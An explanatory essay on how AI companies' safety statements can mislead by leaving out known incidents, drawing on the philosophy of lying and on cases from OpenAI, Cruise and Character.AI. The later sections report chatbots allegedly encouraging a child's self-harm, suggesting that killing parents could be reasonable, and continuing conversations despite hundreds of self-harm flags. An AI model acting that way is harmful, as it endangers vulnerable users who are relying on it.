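# AI companies' safety statements that leave out known incidents, and how to judge whether one is complete

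## How a true safety statement can mislead by what it leaves out

In *Our commitment to community safety*, a post published on 28 April 2026, OpenAI called mass shootings a grave reality and described how it trains its chatbot, ChatGPT, to refuse help with violence, how it looks for dangerous users and when it notifies the police. It did not mention that the person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that February had used ChatGPT, or that OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 without telling the police.

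AI companies publish safety statements to respond to news stories, to accompany new models, and to describe in general terms how they protect people from harm. Outsiders rely heavily on these statements because the companies hold the records needed to check them, such as conversation logs and alerts from monitoring software. Readers who suspect that a claim is false can at least look for facts that contradict it, but they have no claim to check when a statement leaves something out. A statement can therefore pass a line-by-line fact check and still mislead people.

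### The terms

For example, a landlord puts up a notice in a block of flats: "A qualified engineer services every boiler once a year." The notice is true, but it leaves out that one of the boilers leaked carbon monoxide last winter and an ambulance took a tenant to hospital.

| Term | Meaning | In the block of flats |
|---|---|---|
| Safety statement | Any public text in which a company describes the safety of its AI system: a blog post, press statement, open letter or technical report | The notice in the hall |
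| Incident | An event in which an AI system caused, contributed to or nearly caused harm, or acted outside its operator's control | The leak. It would still count if a neighbour had smelled fumes and got the tenant out in time |
| Known incident | An incident that evidence shows the company was aware of when it published the statement | The tenant emailed the landlord about the leak a month before the notice went up |
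| Omission | Leaving a relevant known incident out of a statement, whether or not the company has disclosed it elsewhere | The notice does not mention the leak, though the landlord wrote to the tenants about it in January |
| Concealment | Keeping an incident from everyone entitled to know of it | The landlord tells neither the tenants nor the gas inspector |
| Half-truth | A statement whose every sentence is true but which misleads because a qualifying fact is missing | The engineer does come every year, and on the last visit called this boiler unsafe |
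| Material fact | A fact likely to change what a reasonable reader concludes or does | The leak, for someone deciding whether to rent. The colour of the boiler is not material |
| Overall impression | What a reasonable reader takes from the whole statement | "The heating here is safe" |

Omitting an incident is a much weaker charge than concealing it. Two months before the post, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, had written to Canada's AI minister about Tumbler Ridge. Four days before the post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had apologised for not alerting the police, as Turki (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*. OpenAI therefore left the event out of the post but had not hidden it, though the letter and the apology did not help anyone who read only the post.

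In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), a case about what companies must tell investors, the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from pure omissions. It described half-truths as representations that "state the truth only so far as it goes". In a pure omission, the speaker says nothing and the circumstances give the silence no special meaning. In the Court's example, quoted by SCOTUSblog, a child who has eaten a whole cake tells his parents he had dessert, which is a half-truth, whereas keeping quiet would be a pure omission. Leaving out the same fact can therefore be innocent or misleading, depending on what else the speaker says. A chatbot maker that publishes nothing on violence gives readers no picture of its record on violence, but once it publishes a page on its safeguards against violence, readers will take the page as a picture of that record.

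### Lying, misleading and withholding

On the traditional philosophical definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies by making a statement they believe is false to someone else, intending that person to believe it is true. "Lies of omission" are therefore not lies, because lying requires a statement. Nor is it a lie to say something the speaker knows is true, even if it is meant to deceive. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary truthfully answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but leaves out that she had a date with him the night before.

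The British philosopher Paul Grice explained how answers like Mary's work. He observed that conversation is usually cooperative to some degree, and that listeners assume speakers are following certain maxims. Under the maxim of Quantity, a speaker should be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example of a driver who says she is low on petrol and is told there is a station around the corner. She concludes that the station is open, though nobody has said so, because otherwise the remark would be no use to her. If the other speaker adds "but I don't know whether it is open", she can no longer draw that conclusion, but his first statement doesn't become false.

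When a company's safety statement describes at length how it catches dangerous users but mentions none that it failed to stop, readers tend to assume there were none worth mentioning. Adding a sentence that disclosed such a failure would correct that assumption without making anything else in the statement false, which is a good sign that the assumption came from the omission.

The company can also use Grice's maxims in its defence. Under the maxim of quantity, a speaker should not say too much, and the maxims can conflict. A company that does not yet know whether its chatbot played any part in a killing may have to choose between telling readers less than they want and asserting something for which it lacks evidence. But it can still report what it knows (there was a shooting, the shooter had an account, the company had closed it) and add that the rest is unsettled. Readers of a web page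 also can't ask follow-up questions the way the driver in Grice's example can ask whether the station is open. Some critics think Grice's maxims are too loosely worked out to explain many of the inferences people draw, so the maxims are more useful for predicting what readers are likely to conclude than for proving that any particular reader did.

The philosopher Jennifer Saul rejects the common view that misleading people with true statements is generally less wrong than lying to them. *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, summarises her book's argument. By her definition, people lie when they say something they believe is false and take the setting to be one in which speakers vouch for what they say. Bill Clinton's statement about Monica Lewinsky, "There is no improper relationship", doesn't meet that definition if "is" refers only to the present. One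 defence of the common view, which draws on Kant, holds that people are responsible for the inferences they make, so someone who misleads them is only partly responsible for their false belief. Saul replies by comparing two mugging victims, one who is careful and one who walks through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet on show. She argues that although the second victim helped to bring about the mugging, the mugger is no less guilty.

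The reviewer is uneasy with the comparison because a misled listener has to form the false belief, while the reckless victim doesn't have to do anything for the mugging to happen. This objection seems right for an alert listener who can press for a straight answer, but it is weaker when a company writes for the general public, many of whom have never heard of the event that would change their minds.

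A statement can mislead even if nobody intends it to. Saul's slides on misleading statistics, *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood* (2021), describe a health official who knows that COVID-19 tests have run short and truthfully announces that confirmed rates are declining, without thinking about how this will sound to people who don't know about the shortage. Saul calls this negligent misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many philosophers use "deceive" only for intentional cases and "mislead" for both intentional and unintentional ones. "Mislead" suits company safety statements because outsiders can seldom tell why an incident was left out. The writer may never have heard of it, or a lawyer may have removed it. Readers can judge that the statement misleads without knowing which of these happened.

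Withholding, in the plain sense, is keeping information back without saying anything misleading. It tends to leave people ignorant rather than mistaken. Someone who has no idea what the capital of Estonia is, for example, does not mistakenly believe it is Riga. Philosophers disagree about when withholding becomes deception. Thomas Carson, whose book is reviewed in *Lying and Deception*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, holds that withholding is deceptive when there is a clear expectation, promise or professional obligation to tell. His example is a tax adviser who knows of an exemption and never mentions it to her client. The reviewer is not persuaded that such an expectation alone proves that the adviser intended to deceive. Fallis, in *Lying and omissions*, is less concerned with the label and argues that deceptive omissions can be as misleading and dangerous as lies.

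An AI company that publishes a page about its safety invites people to rely on that page. To that extent, the company creates the expectation Carson describes, even though its relationship to the public is not that of a tax adviser to a client.

### Five things a statement can leave out

The most obvious omission is the incident itself. OpenAI named no act of violence in its April post, although Harrison Dupré listed Tumbler Ridge and several other violent cases involving ChatGPT users in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*. She wrote that a reader with little context would have thought the company's concerns were still theoretical.

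A company may instead acknowledge that a kind of harm occurs without saying how many cases there were or how often they happen. OpenAI wrote that "a limited subset of cases" reaches its in-depth investigations, but gave no figure. Even with a figure, readers would need the total number of users, conversations, miles or test runs, because forty failures in a thousand conversations is a far higher rate than forty in a billion.

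A statement can also leave out what the company knew beforehand. A landlord who says "a boiler leaked last winter" may be telling the truth, but tenants would judge him differently if he added "three weeks after the engineer warned us." Prior knowledge is also the hardest fact for outsiders to discover, because the evidence is in internal messages. In the Tumbler Ridge case, it took reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, which Harrison Dupré recounts, to reveal that OpenAI's reviewers had seen the shooter's conversations and that several had pushed for a call to the authorities.

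A safety statement can also mislead by listing a safeguard without mentioning that it has failed, because readers assume that the listed precautions work. OpenAI wrote that its response to a ban may include steps to detect and stop new accounts by the same person. By then, the company had admitted that the Tumbler Ridge shooter opened a second account after the first was banned.

Finally, a statement can leave out why the company published it when it did, which would help readers tell whether it shows foresight or is a reply. OpenAI gave no reason in its post. Harrison Dupré reported that journalists were then asking the company about seven lawsuits from Tumbler Ridge families, which became public the next day, and she thought these had almost certainly prompted the post. The timing strongly supports her inference but doesn't prove it.

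A company may describe an incident in detail but never say that it had a warning, so checking whether its statement mentions the incident is not enough to judge whether the statement is complete.

### Why people dispute what counts as an incident

A company may deny that there was an incident to leave out. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of "incident" as of July 2025, so they used a working definition that covers both events that did harm and near misses, which could have done harm but did not.

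The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms, uses a looser standard of proof. Its editors' manual, Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), defines an incident as an *alleged* harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Editors do not consider a system implicated if the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. A system can be implicated even if it was not the sole cause and its developer broke no law. For near harm, the guide calls for an outside intervention. For example, a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, while one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not.

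The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* instead classifies events that could plausibly lead to harm as "hazards". A near miss can therefore be an incident in one register and a hazard in another, and a company that reports "no incidents" may be telling the truth under a definition its readers would not have chosen. A definition of "incident" that also includes AI systems acting outside their operator's control, even if no one is harmed, is broader than the OECD's.

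Causation is harder to settle. Bond (2026) reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that people who had been present at the Tumbler Ridge shooting filed thirty complaints against OpenAI and Altman in September 2026. A complaint establishes only what the plaintiffs say and, once the company has received it, that the company knows of the accusation. Some of the underlying facts are not in doubt: the shooter used ChatGPT, and Altman has apologised because OpenAI did not alert the police. The plaintiffs still have to prove that a call to the police would have saved lives and that executives put the company's image ahead of safety.

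Atherton and McGregor suggest wording for each level of evidence. Editors write "allegedly" or "reportedly" when a lawsuit is pending. They state directly what a company has admitted, but stay cautious about causes it still disputes. When a court or regulator has made a finding, they report it as a finding. If a company settles without admitting wrongdoing, they continue to call the wrongdoing "alleged".

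A safety statement can be incomplete even when it is unclear whether the product caused harm. A company may know that someone died, that a person involved had an account and that it banned the account, yet sincerely deny that its product contributed to the death. Readers would want to know those three facts whether or not the denial is correct. But a chatbot with a vast number of users will attract some groundless accusations, and a statement that listed them all would also mislead. The test for inclusion has to be whether an incident is material, and reasonable people will sometimes disagree about that.

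### The questions to put to each case

1. What did the company know, and when? An internal alert or a letter to a minister counts only if it came before the statement.
2. What did the company say, and to whom? A regulator may have had a full account while the public had a partial one.
3. What would a reader conclude? The reader to imagine is a reasonable person who has the whole statement and has not followed the news.
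4. How did the gap come to light? A document that a court has examined can bear more weight than a plaintiff's paraphrase of one, and a company that corrects its own account differs from one that a reporter caught out.
5. What did the company answer? It may contest the facts, the causal link or the idea that it should have mentioned them at all. If it gave no answer, that is not an admission.

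## Cruise's account of a 2023 robotaxi crash

Outsiders can seldom answer all five of these questions, but they could for Cruise, a driverless taxi company in San Francisco that General Motors controlled. On 2 October 2023, one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise told journalists about the collision and the braking but not about the dragging. Cruise and General Motors later hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to establish what staff had known and whom they had told. Cruise filed the firm's report with a California regulator in January 2024 (Cruise, 2024). The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but they did not interview the regulators. Their account of disputed meetings therefore rests mostly on the memories and messages of Cruise staff.

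### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m., a Nissan with a human driver struck a woman who had walked into a crossing against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 miles per hour when it hit her. It ran over her, stopped, then started moving again.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise also hired, traced the second movement to an error in the car's software. Just before the impact, the sensors that the software used to locate a collision had only the woman's raised leg in view, so the software recorded a hit on the side of the car instead of the front. It therefore pulled the car over out of traffic when it should have made an emergency stop. Exponent estimated that the first stop lasted less than a tenth of a second. The car then reached 7.7 miles per hour with the woman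 underneath.

### What Cruise knew and what it told journalists

Within minutes Cruise had a 14-second clip of the Nissan hitting the woman and throwing her into the Cruise car's path. The San Francisco Fire Department announced that rescuers had found a woman pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle, without mentioning the Nissan. Early news articles blamed Cruise, which was trying to expand in the city. Shortly before midnight David Estrada, who ran government affairs, wrote that the company was "fighting with both arms tied behind our back" if it was too afraid to release "an exonerating video".

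At 12:16 a.m. the communications team drafted background points for reporters, including that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". Cruise posted its press statement at 12:53 a.m. Neither text mentioned the dragging, and Quinn Emanuel concluded that the people who wrote them did not yet know about it. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood on the road, but the lawyers found no sign that this reached the company's leaders overnight.

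That changed between 3:45 and 6:45 a.m.:

- **3:45 a.m.** Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, posted in the company's crisis channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, that the car had moved after the impact. When a colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the vehicle at the time, he answered "I believe so". There were 77 employees in the channel.
- **6:00 a.m.** More than 100 people attended a crisis meeting that discussed the dragging.
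- **6:28 a.m.** Staff received a link to the full 45-second video from the car's nine cameras, which showed the dragging. The file had been ready since 2:14 a.m., but nobody had received an alert.
- **6:45 a.m.** Senior leaders, including the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, discussed whether to correct the public statement and decided to leave it alone. According to one interviewee, they feared that "we would lose credibility by editing a previously agreed upon statement".

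An employee described the leaders as "leaning towards not sharing unless we're backed into a corner". Well into that afternoon, staff kept showing reporters a 21-second clip that ended at the impact and giving out a statement that said the car had come to a complete stop. CNBC, ABC News and Engadget all published versions of that statement.

On 5 October a *Forbes* reporter asked Cruise about the dragging after hearing about it from Aaron Peskin, president of the city's Board of Supervisors. Cruise decided not to respond. The next day *Forbes* published what appears to have been the first public report of the dragging. Cruise dropped the "complete stop" line only on 13 October, after one of its lawyers wrote, "I don't think we can say this."

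### Letting the video speak for itself

Cruise briefed five sets of officials on 3 October. Its usual practice was to give a short overview of an incident, play the video and wait for questions. Staff described this as letting "the video speak for itself".

| Officials | What Cruise showed them | What Cruise told them about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's Office, morning | The full video, over a poor connection | Nothing. An adviser noticed the car move again, according to a Cruise manager, but did not ask about dragging |
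| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), 10:30 a.m. | The full video, which kept cutting out. Wood also paused it after the impact and did not restart it | Nothing |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), 11:30 a.m. | Disputed. Most Cruise attendees remember the full video, with glitches. The DMV says the footage ended at the first stop | Nothing |
| California Public Utilities Commission, about 12:30 p.m., by telephone | Nothing. Cruise's employee says he offered the video; the official he called denies it | Nothing |
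| City transport, police and fire officials, 3:30 p.m. | The full video, several times and without glitches | Confirmed it when officials asked |

Cruise staff had prepared to discuss the dragging if somebody raised it. According to notes from a planning session before the NHTSA meeting, deputy general counsel Alicia Fenrick called it the "Biggest issue candidly". The regulators did not see that part of the video, so they did not ask about it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. A Cruise lawyer told a colleague afterwards that the meeting had gone "as well as it could", but that the video had cut out before the car started moving again. Cruise sent NHTSA the complete file at 1:40 p.m.

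The California DMV didn't receive its copy of the video until 13 October, and only after asking for it. The department wrote in its *Order of Suspension* (2023) that it had learned of the second movement from another government agency. A forensic search of Wood's computer did not show which video he had played. Quinn Emanuel thought it more likely that he had played, or tried to play, the full one, but considered the argument "beside the point" because no one from Cruise had told the DMV in words that the car dragged the woman.

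The video played properly at the afternoon meeting with city officials, and they asked almost at once whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it. Two of Cruise's representatives were also seeing the footage for the first time, and one described the car's second movement as a "jolt of lightning". A video can therefore disclose a fact if the connection holds and the audience watches to the end. Several Cruise employees recalled that some DMV officials had looked away in shock. Telling the DMV officials that the car had moved with the woman underneath it would have avoided both problems.

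Quinn Emanuel called the practice "a fundamentally flawed approach", but did not find that employees had set out to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. Its best argument was that a company planning to hide the dragging from the DMV would hardly have sent NHTSA the complete video on the same day. That is good evidence against concealment from regulators, but not from journalists, because senior leaders knew about the dragging when they decided not to tell the press.

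### The written crash report

NHTSA also requires companies that make or operate automated vehicles to report certain crashes in writing, under an order it first issued in June 2021. NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise, signed in September 2024, sets out the version of that order that applied in 2023. A company had one calendar day to report a crash and had to file an update on the tenth day. If it later learned something material, it had to update the report again by the middle of the following month. The form called for "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".

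The paralegal who drafted these reports for Cruise said he had not known about the dragging. He sent his draft to Fenrick, another lawyer and a communications director. In the revised version, the Nissan had "deflected" the pedestrian in front of the Cruise car instead of "launching" her there, but Quinn Emanuel found that nobody had discussed adding the dragging. Cruise filed the report that afternoon and stated in its ten-day report that there were no updates. It did not tell NHTSA in a crash report that its car had pulled the woman forward until 3 November, after General Motors had pressed for a fuller account.

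Some employees argued that the form asked only about the collision itself. That is hard to reconcile with the words "post-crash details".

### The penalties

On 24 October 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test cars without a driver. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists several grounds, including that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. For the misrepresentation, the suspension order relied on Cruise's failure to disclose the second movement and did not quote any false statement.

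That morning Vogt published a blog post that did describe the dragging, but it also said Cruise had "proactively shared information" with three regulators, "including the full video". The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services, objected to this claim in its *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023), issued on 1 December. The commission had received the video on 19 October, in reply to a formal request for data, and counted 15 days during which Cruise had withheld a full account. About an hour before the post went up, a Cruise vice president had asked on Slack whether the company had shared the video with the commission. The employee responsible replied, "No, we didn't share, but we did offer." The official he had telephoned denied, in a sworn statement filed with the ruling, that he had offered it. Cruise later took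 the post down, according to The Drive's *GM’s Cruise Will Pay a Measly $112K to Put Robotaxis Back*.

The commission also held that omitting essential facts can break its rule against misleading it, even if the company did not intend to mislead. Cruise first offered to settle for $75,000 but eventually paid $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) reported was the maximum, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days. *GM's Cruise To Pay Calif. $112K Fine Over Robotaxi Crash* (Chiem, 2024) reported that the commission approved the settlement on 20 June 2024.

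The federal penalties were larger. Under the consent order of 26 September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and to report regularly on its operations for two years. It had also reviewed its older crash reports and added missing details to four reports of low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

In November 2024 Cruise resolved a criminal charge over the one-day report, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It paid a $500,000 fine and entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold off on a charge as long as the company meets certain terms. Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence the investigation". This admission is in tension with Quinn Emanuel's finding ten months earlier that the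 evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. The law firm had said that its review was continuing, and a company may accept a charge to avoid a trial, so the admission doesn't show which employee intended what. Still, anyone who read only the report Cruise commissioned would have gotten a milder account than the one Cruise later accepted in court.

These three penalties total about $2.1 million. Cruise also paid $8 million to settle with the woman its car had dragged, according to SFist (2024).

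Cruise halted driverless service everywhere in late October 2023 and recalled 950 vehicles in November. Vogt resigned, and in December the company cut 24% of its workforce. By the time Quinn Emanuel reported, 11 employees who had some part in the regulatory briefings had left. In December 2024 General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work and fold the company into its own work on driver assistance. It cited the cost of the business and growing competition, so the crash was not the only cause.

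### Was Cruise only correcting the record?

Cruise's defence, that it had been correcting a false story, has considerable merit. The Nissan did hit the woman first, the fire department had left that out, and Cruise had the footage to prove it. Cruise was entitled to say that it had not caused the initial collision. Quinn Emanuel accepted that the concern was reasonable, but thought Cruise's leaders had let it "overtake everything else".

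The defence is strongest for the first few hours, when the company's leaders did not know about the dragging. It is much weaker after the 6:45 a.m. meeting, because by then Cruise knew that its correction was also incomplete, and in a way that favoured Cruise.

The correction explained who hit the woman first, but people who read about a driverless car on top of a pedestrian also want to know what the car did. Cruise's clip ended at the impact, and its background statement said the car stopped there, so a reasonable reader would conclude that the car had hit a woman it could not avoid and then stayed where it was. The claim of a complete stop was true if a stop of less than a tenth of a second counts, though Quinn Emanuel called it inaccurate. Either way, it gave a false overall impression, and if so brief a stop does count, the claim was close to a textbook half-truth.

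The missing fact was plainly material. The woman was in the road because of the Nissan's driver, but that doesn't explain why the Cruise car drove off with her underneath it. The same failure could recur in any car running the same software, so Cruise had to recall its fleet.

The head of communications argued that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". That may be true, but Cruise chose to describe what its car did, so it could no longer rely on a right to say nothing. Vogt also wanted to avoid showing the woman's injuries, which is a decent reason to keep the footage private but not to leave the dragging out of a written statement.

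Cruise could have told the whole story and still made its correction about the Nissan just as well. It could have said that the Nissan's driver hit the woman and fled, that the Cruise car then ran over her, stopped, and moved about 20 feet with her underneath, and that engineers were finding out why.

### Why investigators could prove it

Most of all, they had a recording from the car's cameras and sensors, which showed what happened to within fractions of a second. The crash also took place on a public street, where other people were filming. One Cruise engineer pointed out that a layperson could compare footage from before the impact with videos on social media and work out that the car had moved. Conversations with a chatbot also leave a detailed record, but they happen in private, and often only the company and the user have a copy.

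The crash form mattered because it required specific information by a fixed deadline. Whether Cruise should have mentioned the dragging in a press statement was debatable, but omitting it from the form's box for "post-crash details" broke a rule. Chatbot makers have not had to file an equivalent form within a day of a user's death, although newer laws give AI developers some reporting duties.

Investigators could also read employees' timestamped messages to one another. Cruise had a strong reason to open its files. It could not run driverless cars in California without a permit, and the DMV would not consider giving its permits back until Cruise explained why it had not shared complete data. A company can offer a chatbot to the public without such a permit. Its internal messages usually come out through a lawsuit or a leak, as they did when the *Wall Street Journal* reported on OpenAI's handling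 of the Tumbler Ridge account.

Finally, nobody disputed that the car had dragged the woman, though the DMV wrote only that the movement "may have caused" further injury. By contrast, when a person dies after months of talking to a chatbot, the company can dispute whether its product played any part.

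## Posts by Character.AI and OpenAI after teenagers' suicides

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, a site where people chat with AI characters based on fictional, famous or invented people. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She claimed that its platform was responsible for his death and that the company knew or "should have known" its product would harm minors, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024).

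On 23 October 2024, Character.AI linked on X to a blog post about new safety features. The blog post said a pop-up would now direct users to a suicide prevention line if they typed certain phrases. It also promised a reminder after an hour on the site, clearer notices that the characters were not real people, and better detection of unsuitable content, especially for under-18s. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* pointed out that the blog post did not cite Setzer's death. The message on X referred to the death without naming him, saying "We are heartbroken by the tragic loss of one of our users" and offering condolences to the family.

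The message on X shows that the company knew of the death and wasn't hiding it. But anyone who found the blog post through a search engine, or a year later, would have read about a pop-up for people in crisis and seen no sign that a user had died.

The pop-up also worked less well than a reader would have assumed. The following week, Harrison Dupré's *After Teen’s Suicide, Character.AI Is Still Hosting Dozens of Suicide-Themed Chatbots* described 16 test conversations with characters that claimed to support people in distress. The pop-up appeared in three of them, and the testers could ignore it and carry on. Many plain statements of suicidal intent did not trigger it. Character.AI did not answer her questions, but after she sent them, more phrases began to trigger the pop-up.

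Character.AI had written that the pop-up responds to "certain phrases", which was true, but a reader would expect those to include the most obvious ones, so the sentence comes close to a half-truth. Sixteen conversations with hand-picked characters can't show how often the pop-up failed across the site. There is also no evidence that the company knew of the problem when it published the post, though it did know once a reporter had written to it. Weeks later, after another safety update, Futurism tested the pop-up again and found that little had changed.

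### From a pop-up to a ban on teenagers' chats

In December 2024 two families in Texas sued Character.AI over the treatment of children aged 11 and 17. They alleged that a chatbot encouraged one child to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. As news of the lawsuit spread, the company announced a separate model for teenagers, designed to steer away from "sensitive or suggestive content".

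Ten months later, Character.AI decided to bar users under 18 from open-ended chats. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reported that the ban would take effect by 25 November 2025, with a limit of two hours a day until then. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the ban affected about 10% of the site's 20 million users. The company explained that news reports and regulators had raised questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly".

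With that phrase, Character.AI accepted that filters might not be enough. A year earlier, in October 2024, it had presented the danger as one that better filters could reduce. It also told readers that it was responding to outside pressure, so they were unlikely to think it had imposed the ban through foresight alone. But in explaining the decision, it cited news reports, regulators, safety experts and parents, and left out the families who were suing it. It also did not say what the news reports were about.

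Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step". She told Nolan that the company had not explained how it would check ages, or considered how suddenly losing a chatbot might affect children who had come to depend on it.

Garcia's case never went to trial. The judge had allowed most of her claims to go ahead and rejected Character.AI's argument that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by* (2025) noted. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in principle to settle with several families. They did not disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings. The court dismissed Garcia's lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI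 agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The claim that the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death therefore remains an allegation. The settlement also made it less likely that a trial would reveal what Character.AI knew and when.

Character.AI's owner, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in October 2026. Two days later, a group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale had to address child safety and privacy. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they alleged that the company had marketed its product as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks". The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) put their number at 40 and warned that a buyer could reverse the limits on minors because they were voluntary.

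The company planned to auction the platform on 1 December, along with the private chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts. Duncan (2026) wrote in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* that over 2.1 million of those accounts belonged to registered minors. Oregon's attorney general asked the court to block the sale of the chats.

### What OpenAI published on the day the Raines sued

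Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August 2025, in the first lawsuit of its kind against the company. OpenAI published a post the same day, after news outlets reported the lawsuit (Hendrix, 2025, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*).

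In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI said it had planned to write after its next major update, but "recent heartbreaking cases of people using ChatGPT in the midst of acute crises" had persuaded it to share more sooner. It gave no reason for publishing its April 2026 post on violence. But readers cannot tell from the 2025 phrase that anyone died, since many people survive an acute crisis. OpenAI also did not mention a lawsuit or say how many cases it had in mind. It was more direct with reporters, saying in a comment that Fortune (2025) published the same day that it was "deeply saddened by Mr. Raine's passing".

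OpenAI did disclose several weaknesses in its product:

- **Long conversations.** Its safeguards worked best in short exchanges, and as a conversation grew, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, yet give an answer that broke its rules many messages later.
- **Missed content.** Some material that the company meant to block had got through, usually because its classifier (software that scores text for risk) had underestimated how serious it was.
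- **Mania.** ChatGPT might fail to see the danger if a sleepless user announced that they were invincible, and might even encourage the idea.

It also told readers that it did not report users at risk of self-harm to the police, out of respect for their privacy.

The first admission is unusually frank for a company that had been sued hours earlier. The Raines allege much the same weakness, claiming that OpenAI designed GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to draw people into long conversations but tested its safety almost entirely on single prompts. A lawyer thinking only of the trial would probably have cut the admission, but it was also useful to people with no interest in the lawsuit. A parent who read it would have learned that a sensible first answer from ChatGPT did not guarantee sensible answers later in a long conversation.

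OpenAI mostly described this failure as something that might happen, though. It came closest to saying that it had happened when it wrote that there had been "moments when our systems did not behave as intended in sensitive situations". It also wrote that it had "learned over time" about the problem with long conversations, without saying when. If it knew before April 2025, that would matter a great deal to anyone judging how it treated Adam Raine and users like him.

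OpenAI also did not say in the post whether ChatGPT had ever continued a conversation after the company's software had repeatedly flagged the user as at risk. The Raines allege in their complaint that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. They say that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, that ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that he was 16, and that the conversations continued regardless. They also allege that the last image he uploaded received a risk score of 0%.

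OpenAI's explanation, that its classifier underestimated risk, would account for the score of 0% but not for the 377 flags, if that figure is right, because in those cases the software did detect the risk. OpenAI said it sent detected threats against other people to human reviewers, who could ban the account or call the police. For users who might harm themselves, it described automatic blocks, supportive replies and hotline numbers, but no human review. A careful reader could have noticed this gap in the safeguards, but could not have learned from the post that a family was blaming it for their son's death.

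Responding to the complaint in court that November, OpenAI called the death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it. It said the chatbot had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he started using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The appeals to seek help and the 377 flags could both be real, because OpenAI itself gave the example in August of a chatbot that suggests a hotline at first but later breaks its rules.

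### What the October 2025 figures measure

Two months after the first post, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the percentages of users who showed signs of distress. The only user count in OpenAI's posts from this period is in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published four months later, which reported more than 900 million weekly users. The table below combines the percentages with that count.

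| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | Number of people, if 900 million use ChatGPT in a week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.35 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.35 million |

If ChatGPT had fewer users in October 2025 than in February 2026, the October numbers would be proportionally lower. Each 100 million weekly users adds 70,000 people to the first row and 150,000 to each of the others. OpenAI called such conversations "extremely rare", which is true as a share of users, since 0.15% is about one person in 670. But a reader who saw only the word "rare" would be unlikely to guess that it could describe more than a million people a week.

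Many of these people would have been in distress even if they had never used ChatGPT, and some may have found it helpful, so they should not be counted as people harmed by it. The rows can't be added together, because one person may appear in more than one. The weekly figures are also a poor guide to the total for a whole year, because some people will appear in several weeks and others only once.

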